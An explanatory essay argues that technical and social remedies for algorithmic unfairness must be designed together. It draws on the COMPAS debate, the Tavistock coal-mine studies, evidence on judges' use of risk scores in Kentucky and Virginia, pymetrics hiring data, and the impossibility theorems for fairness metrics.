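# Sociotechnical framing of AI fairness: why technical and social remedies must be designed together

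## What technical remedies, social remedies and sociotechnical systems are

Algorithmic fairness is the field of research and policy concerned with computer-based scores and predictions that treat some groups of people worse than others. Lenders score loan applicants, employers rank candidates, hospitals select patients for extra care, and courts estimate who is likely to be arrested again. There are two broad kinds of response to unfair results. A technical remedy changes something inside the computation: the data, the outcome that the model learns to predict, the model itself, its score, or the cut-off at which officials start to treat people differently. A social remedy changes the laws, services, budgets, working practices or living conditions around the computation. In the sociotechnical view, each kind of remedy depends on the other for its effect, so people should choose them together.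 Researchers studying British coal mines coined the word "sociotechnical" around 1950 for a system in which people, institutions and technology produce an outcome together and none of them explains it alone.

### A release decision in Broward County

In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail in 2013 filled in a questionnaire. Their answers went into COMPAS, a commercial program from Northpointe, and the county used the resulting scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The score was one part of a decision process, which runs from data and label through model, threshold and human decision to the consequence for a person.

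The data came partly from defendants and partly from their criminal records. There were 137 questions, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, and Northpointe disclosed that its formula included education and employment.

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, often a stand-in for what matters. Northpointe's guide for practitioners described that outcome as a new misdemeanor or felony offence within two years. Counties record arrests and charges rather than offences themselves, so ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the investigative newsroom's account of its test of the tool, counted new arrests. An arrest depends both on what a person did and on where the police were looking. The label also fitted the county's question badly. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp,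 in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, pointed out that Northpointe had developed its recidivism scales on people under supervision after a conviction, while tools for use before trial usually predict other outcomes, such as failure to appear in court. COMPAS had a separate scale for failure to appear, but ProPublica did not analyse it.

The model turned the answers into a score from 1 to 10, using a calculation that Northpointe declined to share. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high", and told agencies in its guide that medium and high scores draw more interest from supervisors than low ones. That makes 5 the working threshold for different treatment. A human then decided whether to release or hold the person. Someone who sits in jail for weeks may lose a job, and employment is one of the formula's inputs, so the decision in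 one case can affect the person's score in the next.

Anyone who wants to make this decision fairer could intervene at any of the six points. The remedies below are examples of what they might do.

| Step | A technical remedy | A social remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Drop or reweight the employment questions | Fund job and school programmes that change the answers |
| Label | Predict missed court dates instead of arrests | Change patrol practices so that arrests track offending more closely |
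| Model | Refit the formula under a fairness constraint | Make disclosure of the formula a condition of purchase |
| Threshold | Move the cut-off from 5 to 8 | Pay for supervision, so that the county can safely release people with medium scores |
| Human decision | Show the judge an estimated rate instead of the word "high" | Give the judge more time and the defendant a lawyer at the hearing |
| Consequence | Record what happens after release and retrain on it | Send court reminders, provide transport, shorten detention |

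Some of these entries depend on each other. Predicting missed court dates gives a label closer to the judge's question, but people miss court because they lack bus fare or a babysitter, so the score would then reflect a different social condition. The effects of a higher cut-off also depend on what the county does for the additional people it releases.

### Three ways to measure fairness, and the dispute over COMPAS

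A fairness metric is a statistic that compares a model's scores, selections or errors across groups. Three matter for almost everything that follows, and the public argument over COMPAS in 2016 depended on how they differ.

The first metric, equal selection rates, is met when the same share of each group scores above the threshold. Equal error rates are met when the same share of each group's members who are not arrested again were wrongly flagged (false positives), and the same share of those who are arrested again were rated low risk (false negatives). The last metric is met when a score means the same thing for every group, so that people with the same score are arrested again at the same rate.

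In May 2016 ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that COMPAS erred very differently for Black and white defendants. The analysis covered 7,214 defendants with at least two years of follow-up, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white. ProPublica counted a medium or high score as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a flag (selection rate) | 59% | 35% |
| Not rearrested, but flagged (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
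| Rearrested, but scored low (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged, and then rearrested (meaning of a flag) | 63% | 59% |

Black and white defendants are flagged at very different rates and have very different error rates, but those who are flagged are rearrested at similar rates. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis. So did Flores and colleagues, who had no stake in selling the tool and said they were not advocating for it. They compared rearrest rates within each risk band and found that 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants were rearrested in the low band, 53 and 56 percent in the medium band, and 73 and 75 percent in the high band. They considered this the proper test of bias and concluded that COMPAS passed it.

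Both sides had their arithmetic roughly right, but they were measuring different things. Their measurements differ because the groups have different base rates, the share of each group that shows the predicted outcome. In the data that Flores and colleagues used, the base rate was 52 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. Mathematicians have since proved that when base rates differ, no imperfect score can have both the same error rates and the same meaning for each group.

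Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data processing error that inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate to 45.1 percent. Correcting the cut-off date lowers it to 36.2 percent. The bottom row of the table is therefore too high, but the error barely affects the rows on false positives and false negatives that ProPublica based its case on. The ratio of false positives between Black and white defendants also depends on the threshold, rising from about two to about three when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags.

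Flores and colleagues also argued that the unequal base rates reflect how defendants behave and how the justice system works, and are not evidence against the test. One can accept this and still ask what the county should do about the unequal rates. A metric measures a difference between groups at one point in the decision process, but it does not show whether that difference arose in the formula, in the patrol routes or in the job market. Where it arose affects which remedy could work.

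### From the coal face to information systems

The idea that such questions must be settled for technology and institutions together has a long history outside computing. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body, was looking for ways to raise industrial output without heavy spending. Coal was Britain's main source of power, but productivity in the recently nationalised mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, revisited his old pit in South Yorkshire and reported a new seam, the Haighmoor. His colleague Trist, who visited the seam, describes it in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). Small groups of men swapped roles and shifts and ran their own affairs with very little supervision. They had few accidents and absences, and their output was high. In the rest of the pit, the "longwall"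 method placed many men and machines along one extended coal face and split the work into single tasks under supervisors whom Trist calls coercive.

The regional coal board feared the consequences of giving work groups that much autonomy. It stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in print, so Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper dealt with the conventional longwall. *Socio-Technical Approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues at the Institute, nevertheless dates the practice of treating each production unit as a socio-technical system to that first study.

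Better evidence comes from *Alternative Work Organizations*, in which Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall faces in the Durham coalfield. Both were in the same seam and had the same cutting technology and list of tasks. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own pay. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal behind for the next shift to dig out. Extra work that one group had made for another took up a quarter of all time at the face. On the other face, 41 men shared a single pay note and arranged their own rotation through tasks and shifts. Absence was 8.2 percent there, compared with 20.0 percent on the conventional face, and output was 95 percent of the face's estimated potential, compared with 67 percent. Some of that gap is due to poorer haulage on the conventional face, which these figures do not adjust for, and a comparison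 of two teams cannot rule out differences between the men. But the cutting machinery cannot explain the result, because it was the same on both faces.

Trist's colleague Fred Emery later named this lesson joint optimization. An organisation that perfects its technical and social systems separately will end up with a worse whole, because each system limits the other. Mumford's *Socio-Technical Design* describes the method that grew out of this idea. Designers should give human and technical needs equal weight wherever possible, specify no more than is essential, and expect never to finish, since conditions keep changing. Mumford reports that many European companies tried the approach in the 1970s, but few of the attempts lasted, even where trials went well. Managers found bureaucracy safer, engineers saw a threat to their standing, and workers often assumed that any change from management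 would be for the worse.

Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief from the research institute Data & Society, trace the word "sociotechnical" through two academic traditions. Scholars of management and information systems (the study of how organisations use computing) kept the practical aim of making software and workplace fit each other. Science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape science and machines, adopted the term somewhat later for a different purpose. Wiebe Bijker used it to explain why some early bicycle designs survived and others did not, partly because of ideas about what women should be free to do. Sheila Jasanoff wrote of "sociotechnical imaginaries", the visions of a good technological future around which nations organise their policy. Chen and Metcalf say both traditions treat technology and society as inextricable, which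 is a stronger claim than the truism that each influences the other. They also complain that policymakers and AI companies now use the word so loosely that it can mean "ethical" or "too hard".

### Fairness as a product of mutual influence

*A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021) brought the information-systems tradition to algorithmic fairness. It reviewed 310 articles and found that technical and social researchers had trouble communicating. Technical researchers tended to assume that a moral or legal idea of fairness can be turned into a formula without losing any of its meaning, and that a method that works on a few standard datasets will work in new settings. Researchers with a social outlook often treated all fairness algorithms as one black box, overlooking that some need data on race or sex while others alter the training data. They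 also spent much effort on assigning blame, either to the algorithm or to the people behind it.

Dolata and colleagues define algorithmic fairness more broadly, to include both algorithmic and organisational means, and judge it by whether the whole decision process produces systematic discrimination. Such a process has a social component (judges, prison staff, inmates, lawyers and the rules they work under), a technical component, the information that passes between them, and an environment that reacts to the results. These parts keep adjusting to one another. For example, staff develop new habits in response to a score, and developers retrain the model on the decisions staff have made. Dolata and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can predict from an improvement in the model alone that the system will be fairer.

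The paper's running example is a loop. A tool that treats low income as a sign of risk gives a prisoner a high score, so the prisoner is released later. The extra time in prison lowers the person's income, which raises the score next time. An engineer could break the loop by removing income from the model, and a government could break it by helping former prisoners find work. Each remedy would change how much good the other could still do. The loop is hypothetical, and the paper combines a literature review with a theory. It gives reasons to expect social and technical choices to interact, but finding out how strongly they interact in a real court or bank would require empirical research.

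### Describing a mixture and designing for it

People use "sociotechnical" to make two different claims. The descriptive claim is that social and technical causes both contribute to the outcome. The design claim is that technical and social remedies should be chosen together, each in light of its effect on the other, an approach called joint design. The design claim doesn't follow from the descriptive one without a further premise, though people who accept the description often assume it does.

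Let *U*(*t*, *s*) be the amount of unfairness that remains after a technical choice *t* and a social choice *s*. Suppose the two effects add up, so that *U*(*t*, *s*) = *f*(*t*) + *g*(*s*), and the choices draw on separate budgets. The outcome depends on both choices, so it is accurate to call it sociotechnical. Yet the best *t* is the same whatever *s* is, so an engineering team and a ministry can find the best pair without consulting each other. Joint design is worth the extra effort only where the effect of one choice depends on the other, or where both compete for the same money.

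An example from Dolata and colleagues shows how that can happen. Lawmakers who want to prevent discrimination may forbid organisations to collect data on race, while engineers with the same aim may build a correction that needs those data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unfairness starts at 10. The ban alone lowers it to 8, because clerks can no longer act on information they do not see. The correction alone lowers it to 6. Together they lower it only to 8, rather than the 4 expected from adding the two gains, because the ban disables the correction. The people affected are then worse off than with the correction alone.

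The case for joint design therefore depends on interactions of this kind. Where they are weak, organisations lose little by keeping the division of labour that most already practise.

### Injustice that needs no culprit

The social conditions reflected in a score often arise without anyone intending them. In political philosophy, the term for such conditions is structural injustice. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, defines it as a state in which institutions, through the combined actions of many people, put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their capacities, while giving others power or abundance. Young distinguishes it from an individual's wrongful act and from a state's deliberately repressive policy. It arises as people pursue their own goals within accepted rules.

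Young's example is the clothing trade. A retailer orders through an importer, the importer through an exporter, and the exporter through a contractor with many small workshops. People at most firms in the chain feel hard pressed by competition, and the workshops at the end are often close to insolvency. The people who sew the clothes work in dangerous rooms for less than the legal minimum wage. Young acknowledges that some employers in the chain do wrong, but argues that punishing them would leave in place the pressures that make such workshops normal. Everyone who takes part, including those who are not to blame, shares a forward-looking responsibility to change the arrangement.

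The county's score can follow the same pattern. An employer closes a plant, a police chief sends patrols where the calls come from, a vendor fits a formula to the arrest records, and a judge reads the result carefully. Each acts within the rules, yet one group of defendants still waits for trial in jail more often than another, and a search for a biased person or line of code may find nothing.

Engineers and social scientists tend to focus on different aspects of fairness. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) reviews 45 texts from software engineering and 25 from the human sciences. All 45 engineering texts define fairness through the distribution of results, as an absence of discrimination in the system's outputs. The human-science texts start from structural inequality and power. The review may overstate this contrast, since its selection rules for human-science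 texts explicitly admitted critiques of engineers' work. The contrast still helps explain why a statistician and a sociologist can both call a tool "unfair" and have different repairs in mind.

### The argument for joint design

With these terms in place, the sociotechnical argument takes four steps.

1. **Fairness belongs to the whole decision process.** What a person can justly complain of is the treatment they receive, and data, label, model, threshold, human decision and consequence all help to produce it. A fair model is at most one part of a fair decision.
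2. **Social conditions limit technical remedies.** Unequal base rates, skewed records and harsh consequences restrict what any change to a model or threshold can achieve.
3. **Technical choices limit social remedies.** A new service or a new law reaches people through labels, scores and cut-offs, and a badly chosen label can send the help to the wrong people.
4. **So people should design the two together**, at least wherever the effect of one remedy changes with the choice of the other.

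## Whether fairness belongs to the model or to the whole decision process

The first premise is that fairness depends on how the whole decision process treats a person. A developer could accept this and still think testing the model is enough, assuming that a fair model leads to fair decisions. The premise matters in practice only if fairness can be lost or gained between the model's output and what happens to the person. That possibility depends partly on what fairness means and partly on how judges and employers use scores.

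### The abstraction error

Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a black box, describing only its inputs, its outputs and how the two relate. This is called abstraction, and it lets them use the same code in many places. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argued that researchers on fair machine learning had taken abstraction too far. Almost all papers in the field treated the model and its data as the whole system, defined fairness as a property of that system, and left out the court or company that would use it. Selbst and colleagues called this the abstraction error. In their view, fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and the term cannot usefully be applied to a tool considered apart from them.

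"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes three frames, which differ in how much of the decision process they include. In the algorithmic frame, the researcher takes the data and the label as given and asks only how well the model connects them. For a pretrial tool, that means asking how well it predicts missed court dates among new defendants. Fairness can't be defined in this frame. In the data frame, the researcher also questions the inputs and outputs, and so can compare groups, reweight records or replace the label. Most fairness research uses this frame, including the debate over COMPAS. The sociotechnical frame adds the decisions of people and institutions. At a first hearing, a court releases a defendant, sets bail or orders detention, and people judge the system's fairness by these outcomes.

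Once an analysis of fairness includes society, it has no obvious boundary. Selbst and colleagues concede that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They ask for a boundary that includes at least one technical and one social element, and for developers to be open about which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers.

### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues divide the error into five traps. One of them, the framing trap, is promising fairness for a whole system while modeling only part of it. For example, a vendor might guarantee that certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk will keep racial disparity in treatment below a stated percentage. A judge who follows the recommendations only some of the time in effect moves the thresholds, so the guarantee no longer describes what happens. If the judge departs from the tool more readily in some kinds of case,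 the guarantee may not hold at all.

The portability trap arises because programmers like reusable code. Predicting reoffending, loan default and poor job performance are all the same task in machine learning, so a fairness method written for one can look ready for the others even though its assumptions may not hold there. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that engineers in France had designed for use in West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Similarly, courts in different jurisdictions can differ enough that a risk score designed for one fails in another.

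The formalism trap is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. In US employment law, a group's selection rate invites scrutiny if it is below 80 percent of the most selected group's rate. Researchers have turned this "four-fifths rule" into a fairness metric. In court, however, showing such a disparity is only the first step. The employer can reply that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. A formula also cannot determine which errors matter most. In hiring, wrongly screening out an applicant may end that person's chances, while wrongly letting one through gives the employer a little extra work. In criminal justice, the worse error may be a false positive that keeps someone in jail.

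New tools also change the behaviour of the people around them, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. The sociologist Steve Barley found that when CT scanners arrived in two otherwise identical hospitals, radiologists and technicians used them in an existing power struggle over who could run the machine and interpret its results. Judges might likewise defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company made it. Seeing the score every day may also shift their values. Punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only what matters for keeping dangerous people locked up, so judges may come to give that purpose more weight.

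The last is the solutionism trap. Developers who start with a tool and gradually consider more of its context never get to ask whether anyone should build it. If missed court dates mostly reflect poverty, a county may have better uses for its money than predicting them.

Only some of the five traps bear directly on the first premise. The framing and ripple effect traps depend on the testable claim that people respond to scores in ways that change who gets what. The formalism trap is about what fairness means, so it would remain even if every judge obeyed the tool. The solutionism trap concerns when to refuse a tool, and someone could reject that argument and still hold that fairness belongs to the whole decision process. Selbst and colleagues support all five with examples and theory rather than measurements.

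### Equal recommendations and unequal detention

A hypothetical example illustrates the framing trap. A pretrial tool assesses 1,000 defendants in each of two groups and recommends detention for 30 percent of each, so it meets the metric of equal selection rates. Judges release everyone the tool recommends releasing, but they override 20 percent of the detention recommendations in group A and only 5 percent in group B.

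| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 300 | 300 |
| Judge overrides and releases | 60 | 15 |
| Judge detains | 240 (24%) | 285 (28.5%) |

In general, let *r* be the share of a group for whom the tool recommends detention, *o* the share of those people whom judges release anyway, and *u* the share of the others whom judges detain anyway. The group's detention rate is then

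*d* = *r*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *r*)*u*.

Equal values of *r* guarantee equal detention rates, *d*, only when judges override at the same rates for both groups. Otherwise, the detention rates match only if the differences in override rates happen to cancel out.

The gap in the table may or may not be unjust. Judges may know that more people in group A have a relative who will drive them to court, or they may trust group A more. Either way, an auditor who tests only the tool will report no difference, although 45 more people from group B are in jail.

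The developers could close the gap by lowering the tool's recommendation rate for group B to about 25.3 percent, which would bring that group's detention rate down to 24 percent (0.24 ÷ 0.95 = 0.253). The court could instead require judges to give written reasons for every override. Suppose this lowers the override rate for group A to 5 percent, the same as for group B. Either remedy alone would equalize detention rates. But if the developers and the court both act without consulting each other, judges will detain 28.5 percent of group A and 24 percent of group B, which is the original gap with the groups reversed.

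### Judges in Kentucky and Virginia

*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) draws on Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of pretrial risk assessment in Kentucky, where white defendants benefited more than Black defendants from the tool's introduction. The disparity arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within a given county, judges responded to risk scores in much the same way for both races, and white and Black defendants saw similar increases in release. Stevenson did not find that the tool was more biased than the judges.

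Suppose release rates rise by 10 percentage points in rural counties and by 2 points in cities, for both white and Black defendants. If 80 percent of white defendants and 20 percent of Black defendants live in rural counties, and the rest live in cities, the statewide gain is 8.4 points for white defendants and 3.6 for Black defendants. Testing the formula would not reveal the cause. A remedy would have to address how urban judges use the score, or why they hesitate to use it.

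More detailed evidence comes from Virginia, where courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies and sex offences. For nonviolent offenders, the main aim was to keep a large share of those with low scores out of jail and prison. Judges still made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just above and just below the cut-off for a recommendation of diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison. People this close to the cut-off differ little except in the recommendation. Those who narrowly received it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

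The score influenced judges, but they still diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. *Judging Risk*, which combines Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, also found that judges varied widely in how they used the scores and disagreed about the scores' value.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect of adopting risk assessment by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Nonviolent offenders with high scores received longer sentences, and those with low scores received shorter ones. These changes offset each other, so incarceration and average sentence length stayed about the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

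Young people reoffend more, so youth adds heavily to the risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. After courts adopted the tool, the probability of incarceration for young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and their relative sentence length rose by 12 percent. In simulations where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53 percent. Judging the policy from the tool alone would therefore have overestimated the rise in young defendants' relative probability of incarceration almost fourfold.

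Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities across the state, although their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. But disparities grew in the courts whose judges responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores.

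This is close to the invented example, except that Virginia's scores were already unequal, so it does not cleanly show a fair tool becoming unfair in use. Still, defendants with the same score received different sentences. Judges' discretion protected many young defendants but added to racial disparities in some courts. Overrides can also improve decisions. Narayanan cites research in which 10 percent of judges did better than an algorithm's predictions when they overrode it, apparently by using information that the tool lacked.

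Virginia designed its risk score for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at higher risk, but the score lowered incarceration rates and sentence lengths for the group overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political blame for being lenient.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. Deciding how far a recommendation should bind a judge is therefore a decision about fairness, which the accuracy of the score can't settle.

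### One vendor and 156 employers

In high-volume hiring, the model's output is often close to being the decision. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All went through pymetrics, a vendor whose online games measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The company trains its models to pick out applicants who play like the employer's current staff in the role. Applications that score above 0.5 get a "recommend". On average, 41.8 percent do not, and a human is unlikely to consider them further.

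Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each position separately, as US guidelines do. In 10.6 percent of positions, the selection rate for Black applicants was less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group, by a statistically significant margin. These positions received 25.9 percent of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3 percent of positions failed the test, and these received 14.7 percent of their applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most selected group in these positions, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

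Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, written by the researchers for a general audience, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide racial differences within each job. Suppose a tool recommends 70 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for a warehouse job, but 30 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for a finance job. Across both jobs, it recommends half of each group. The researchers' study doesn't establish the article's further claim that these tools increase racial bias, because it didn't observe how the same employers would have hired without them.

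Pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model it builds. In an earlier study funded by the company, researchers inspected seven of its models and confirmed that it had constrained their training to avoid adverse impact. Yet when Bommasani and colleagues applied an ordinary selection-rate metric to each position, they found large group differences in the models' own recommendations for actual applicants. One possible reason is that applicants for a given job differ from the people on whom the company tested its model, but Bommasani and colleagues could not check this because they could not see the development process.

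The study also tested whether a shared vendor leads many employers to reject the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by several of the same researchers, had hypothesised that systems with common components would fail the same individuals more often. Among people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10 percent were recommended for none. If each position rejected 41.8 percent of applicants independently, the figure would be about 3 percent. This comparison is rough because rejection rates vary between positions. Bommasani and colleagues used the actual rate for each position and still found more people with no recommendation than independent decisions would produce, whatever the number of applications. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none.

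Hiring decisions at different employers are not independent, partly because pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days and 42 of its models served more than one employer. When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. But real people apply to far fewer jobs. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 jobs to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

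Repeated rejection doesn't prove error, because a weak candidate would fail at many firms even if each used its own method. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs. They cite an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and rejections followed the pattern expected if each company decided independently. But the experimenters made the résumés equally appealing, which weakens the comparison by removing the differences in quality that might lead employers to reject the same real people.

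Another objection, from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), is that if 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Sharing an algorithm can still change who those ten are, which would be especially worrying if the rejections fell mostly on one race or gender. The objection applies to jobs, which are limited in number, but the pymetrics data cover an early screen that can pass any number of people. A shared vendor could therefore keep more people from reaching a human recruiter without changing how many end up unemployed.

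One employer's decision process may be too small a unit for judging fairness. Someone rejected by ten firms has been through ten processes, and each could look fair on its own. If the combined result is unfair, no single firm can see or correct it.

### Narayanan's stronger claim

Narayanan argues that the whole debate over whether algorithms can be fair rests on a category error. A question about an algorithm's statistical properties has an answer, but that answer has only a tenuous connection to what happens to people. The question that matters a great deal is whether the whole decision-making system is fair, and nobody can answer it by examining the algorithm.

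Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still be locking people up for what they might do, and defendants could still struggle to understand or challenge their scores. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose work Narayanan cites, asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that even short detention does such serious harm that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If that is right, detaining equal shares of every group would still be unjust.

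Hiring tools raise similar problems. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of a job applicant's video, a German assessment tool gave the same performance a much higher score. A tool that scored everyone at random would, on average, pass a test of equal selection rates. Employers also use such tools mostly for lower-paid work, such as jobs in shops and call centres. The burden of performing for a machine therefore falls mainly on people with lower incomes, which a metric applied to one employer's tool cannot measure.

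Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations that set goals, turn them into policies and apply those policies to individual cases. In an ordinary bureaucracy, officials often work out what they value only when they choose between concrete policies, and frontline staff adapt the rules to unusual cases. But an algorithm needs an explicit goal from the start, and if officials do not supply one, engineers may choose whatever is technically convenient. Narayanan argues that in organ transplants, the move to algorithms has favoured utilitarian aims, such as saving the most lives, over other moral considerations, with little public debate.

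These arguments show that an algorithm with good statistics can serve an unjust practice, but not that calling an algorithm unfair is meaningless. One part of a decision process can make the whole less fair, and researchers can test whether it does by changing only that part. In the earlier notation, they check whether *U*(*t*, *s*) changes with *t* while *s* stays fixed. The Virginia cut-off comes close to such a test, because sentences changed with the recommendation while the courts, judges and laws stayed the same.

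Some of Narayanan's own examples support the same view. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias. British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan accepts that the problem in both cases was largely a discriminatory algorithm, and that public scrutiny helped bring about the changes, but considers such cases rare.

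### Metrics as diagnostics

*Fairness and Machine Learning*, the textbook Narayanan wrote with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, takes a more moderate position. In Narayanan's summary, a difference in error rates is meaningful, but fairness metrics are at best diagnostics. They can alert people to discrimination somewhere in the decision process, but people shouldn't treat them as constraints to satisfy. The chapter *Relative notions of fairness* presents statistical criteria as aids for noticing differences between groups, and asks separately why those differences might be wrong. Another chapter, *A broader view of discrimination*, holds that only a small fraction of possible fairness interventions are technical fixes.

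An engineer who uses a metric as a constraint might accept only models whose false positive rates differ by at most two percentage points between groups, then choose the most accurate of them. It is unclear whether this makes anyone better off. An engineer who uses the metric as a diagnostic would look for the source of the gap before choosing a remedy. In the detention example, the tool met its constraint perfectly, but the process still produced unequal results. Applying the same metric to detentions instead of the tool's recommendations reveals the problem.

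The rule against constraints may be too strict where a model's output in practice decides the outcome. Pymetrics could check selection rates among live applicants for each position and require its models to meet the four-fifths standard there. That would probably advance some of the 40,800 applications. It could also advance people less suited to the jobs, and nobody can say how often without evidence of how well the games predict performance.

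The evidence supports a moderate form of the first premise. The fairness that matters to a person belongs to the decision process, and a model's statistics are evidence about that process. How much they reveal depends on how closely decisions follow the score. At the employers that used pymetrics, decisions probably followed the score closely. In Virginia, judges rejected more than half of the recommendations for diversion, so only data on actual sentences could show what the policy did. But a court can't ignore a tool's errors just because judges have the last word, since falling on the wrong side of the Virginia cut-off still made a person more likely to go to prison.

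## Why unequal social conditions limit a fair algorithm

Even if judges always followed the tool's score, developers could not make the tool fair by every metric, because the groups it scores live in different conditions and have different base rates. This second step in the argument for joint design is partly a mathematical proof, but people disagree about what a court or a company should do in response.

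### Equally good predictions, unequal errors

A hypothetical tool assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants each. Within two years, 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B will be arrested again. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of the people who will be rearrested, and 60 percent of those it flags will be rearrested.

In group A, 500 people will be rearrested, and the tool flags 300 of them. If those 300 are 60 percent of its flags, it must also have flagged 200 of the 500 people who will not be rearrested, a false positive rate of 40 percent. In group B, the tool correctly flags 120 people and wrongly flags 80. But 800 people in group B will not be rearrested, so the false positive rate is only 10 percent.

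| | Group A | Group B | Group A after reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will be rearrested (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correct flags | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Will not be rearrested | 500 | 800 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 17% |

In the last column, an upstream reform such as better schooling or housing has cut group A's base rate to 30 percent. Predictions are no better than before, yet the false positive rate has fallen by more than half.

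The general rule comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *v* the share of flags that are right, and *m* the share of true cases that the tool misses. Then

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

In the example, the last two factors multiply to 0.4 for both groups. Only the first factor differs. It is 1 for group A, 0.25 for group B, and about 0.43 for group A after the reform. Two groups with the same *v* and *m* can have equal false positive rates only if their base rates are also equal.

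Base rates in the COMPAS data also differ by race, so any threshold that made a flag equally reliable for Black and white defendants had to produce some gap in error rates. The same equation explains both ProPublica's finding and Northpointe's defence.

### The proof and its two exceptions

Replacing a flag with a finer score does not avoid the conflict, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They set three conditions for scores meant as probabilities. Among people with a score of 0.3, 30 percent of each group should turn out to be true cases, and likewise for every other score. The average score of true cases should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of everyone else.

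The proof needs only two equations. Let *y* be the average score of people who will be rearrested and *x* the average score of people who will not. By the first condition, the scores in each group add up to the number of people in it who will be rearrested. For groups A and B this gives

500*x* + 500*y* = 500

800*x* + 200*y* = 200.

The first simplifies to *x* + *y* = 1 and the second to 4*x* + *y* = 1, so *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. This means prediction must be perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who will be rearrested and 0 for everyone else. With equal base rates, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. A score can meet all three conditions only in these two cases, and a score that nearly meets them must be close to one of the two. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the result holds however people arrive at the scores, so a court would not avoid it by replacing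 the tool with a judge's own estimates of risk.

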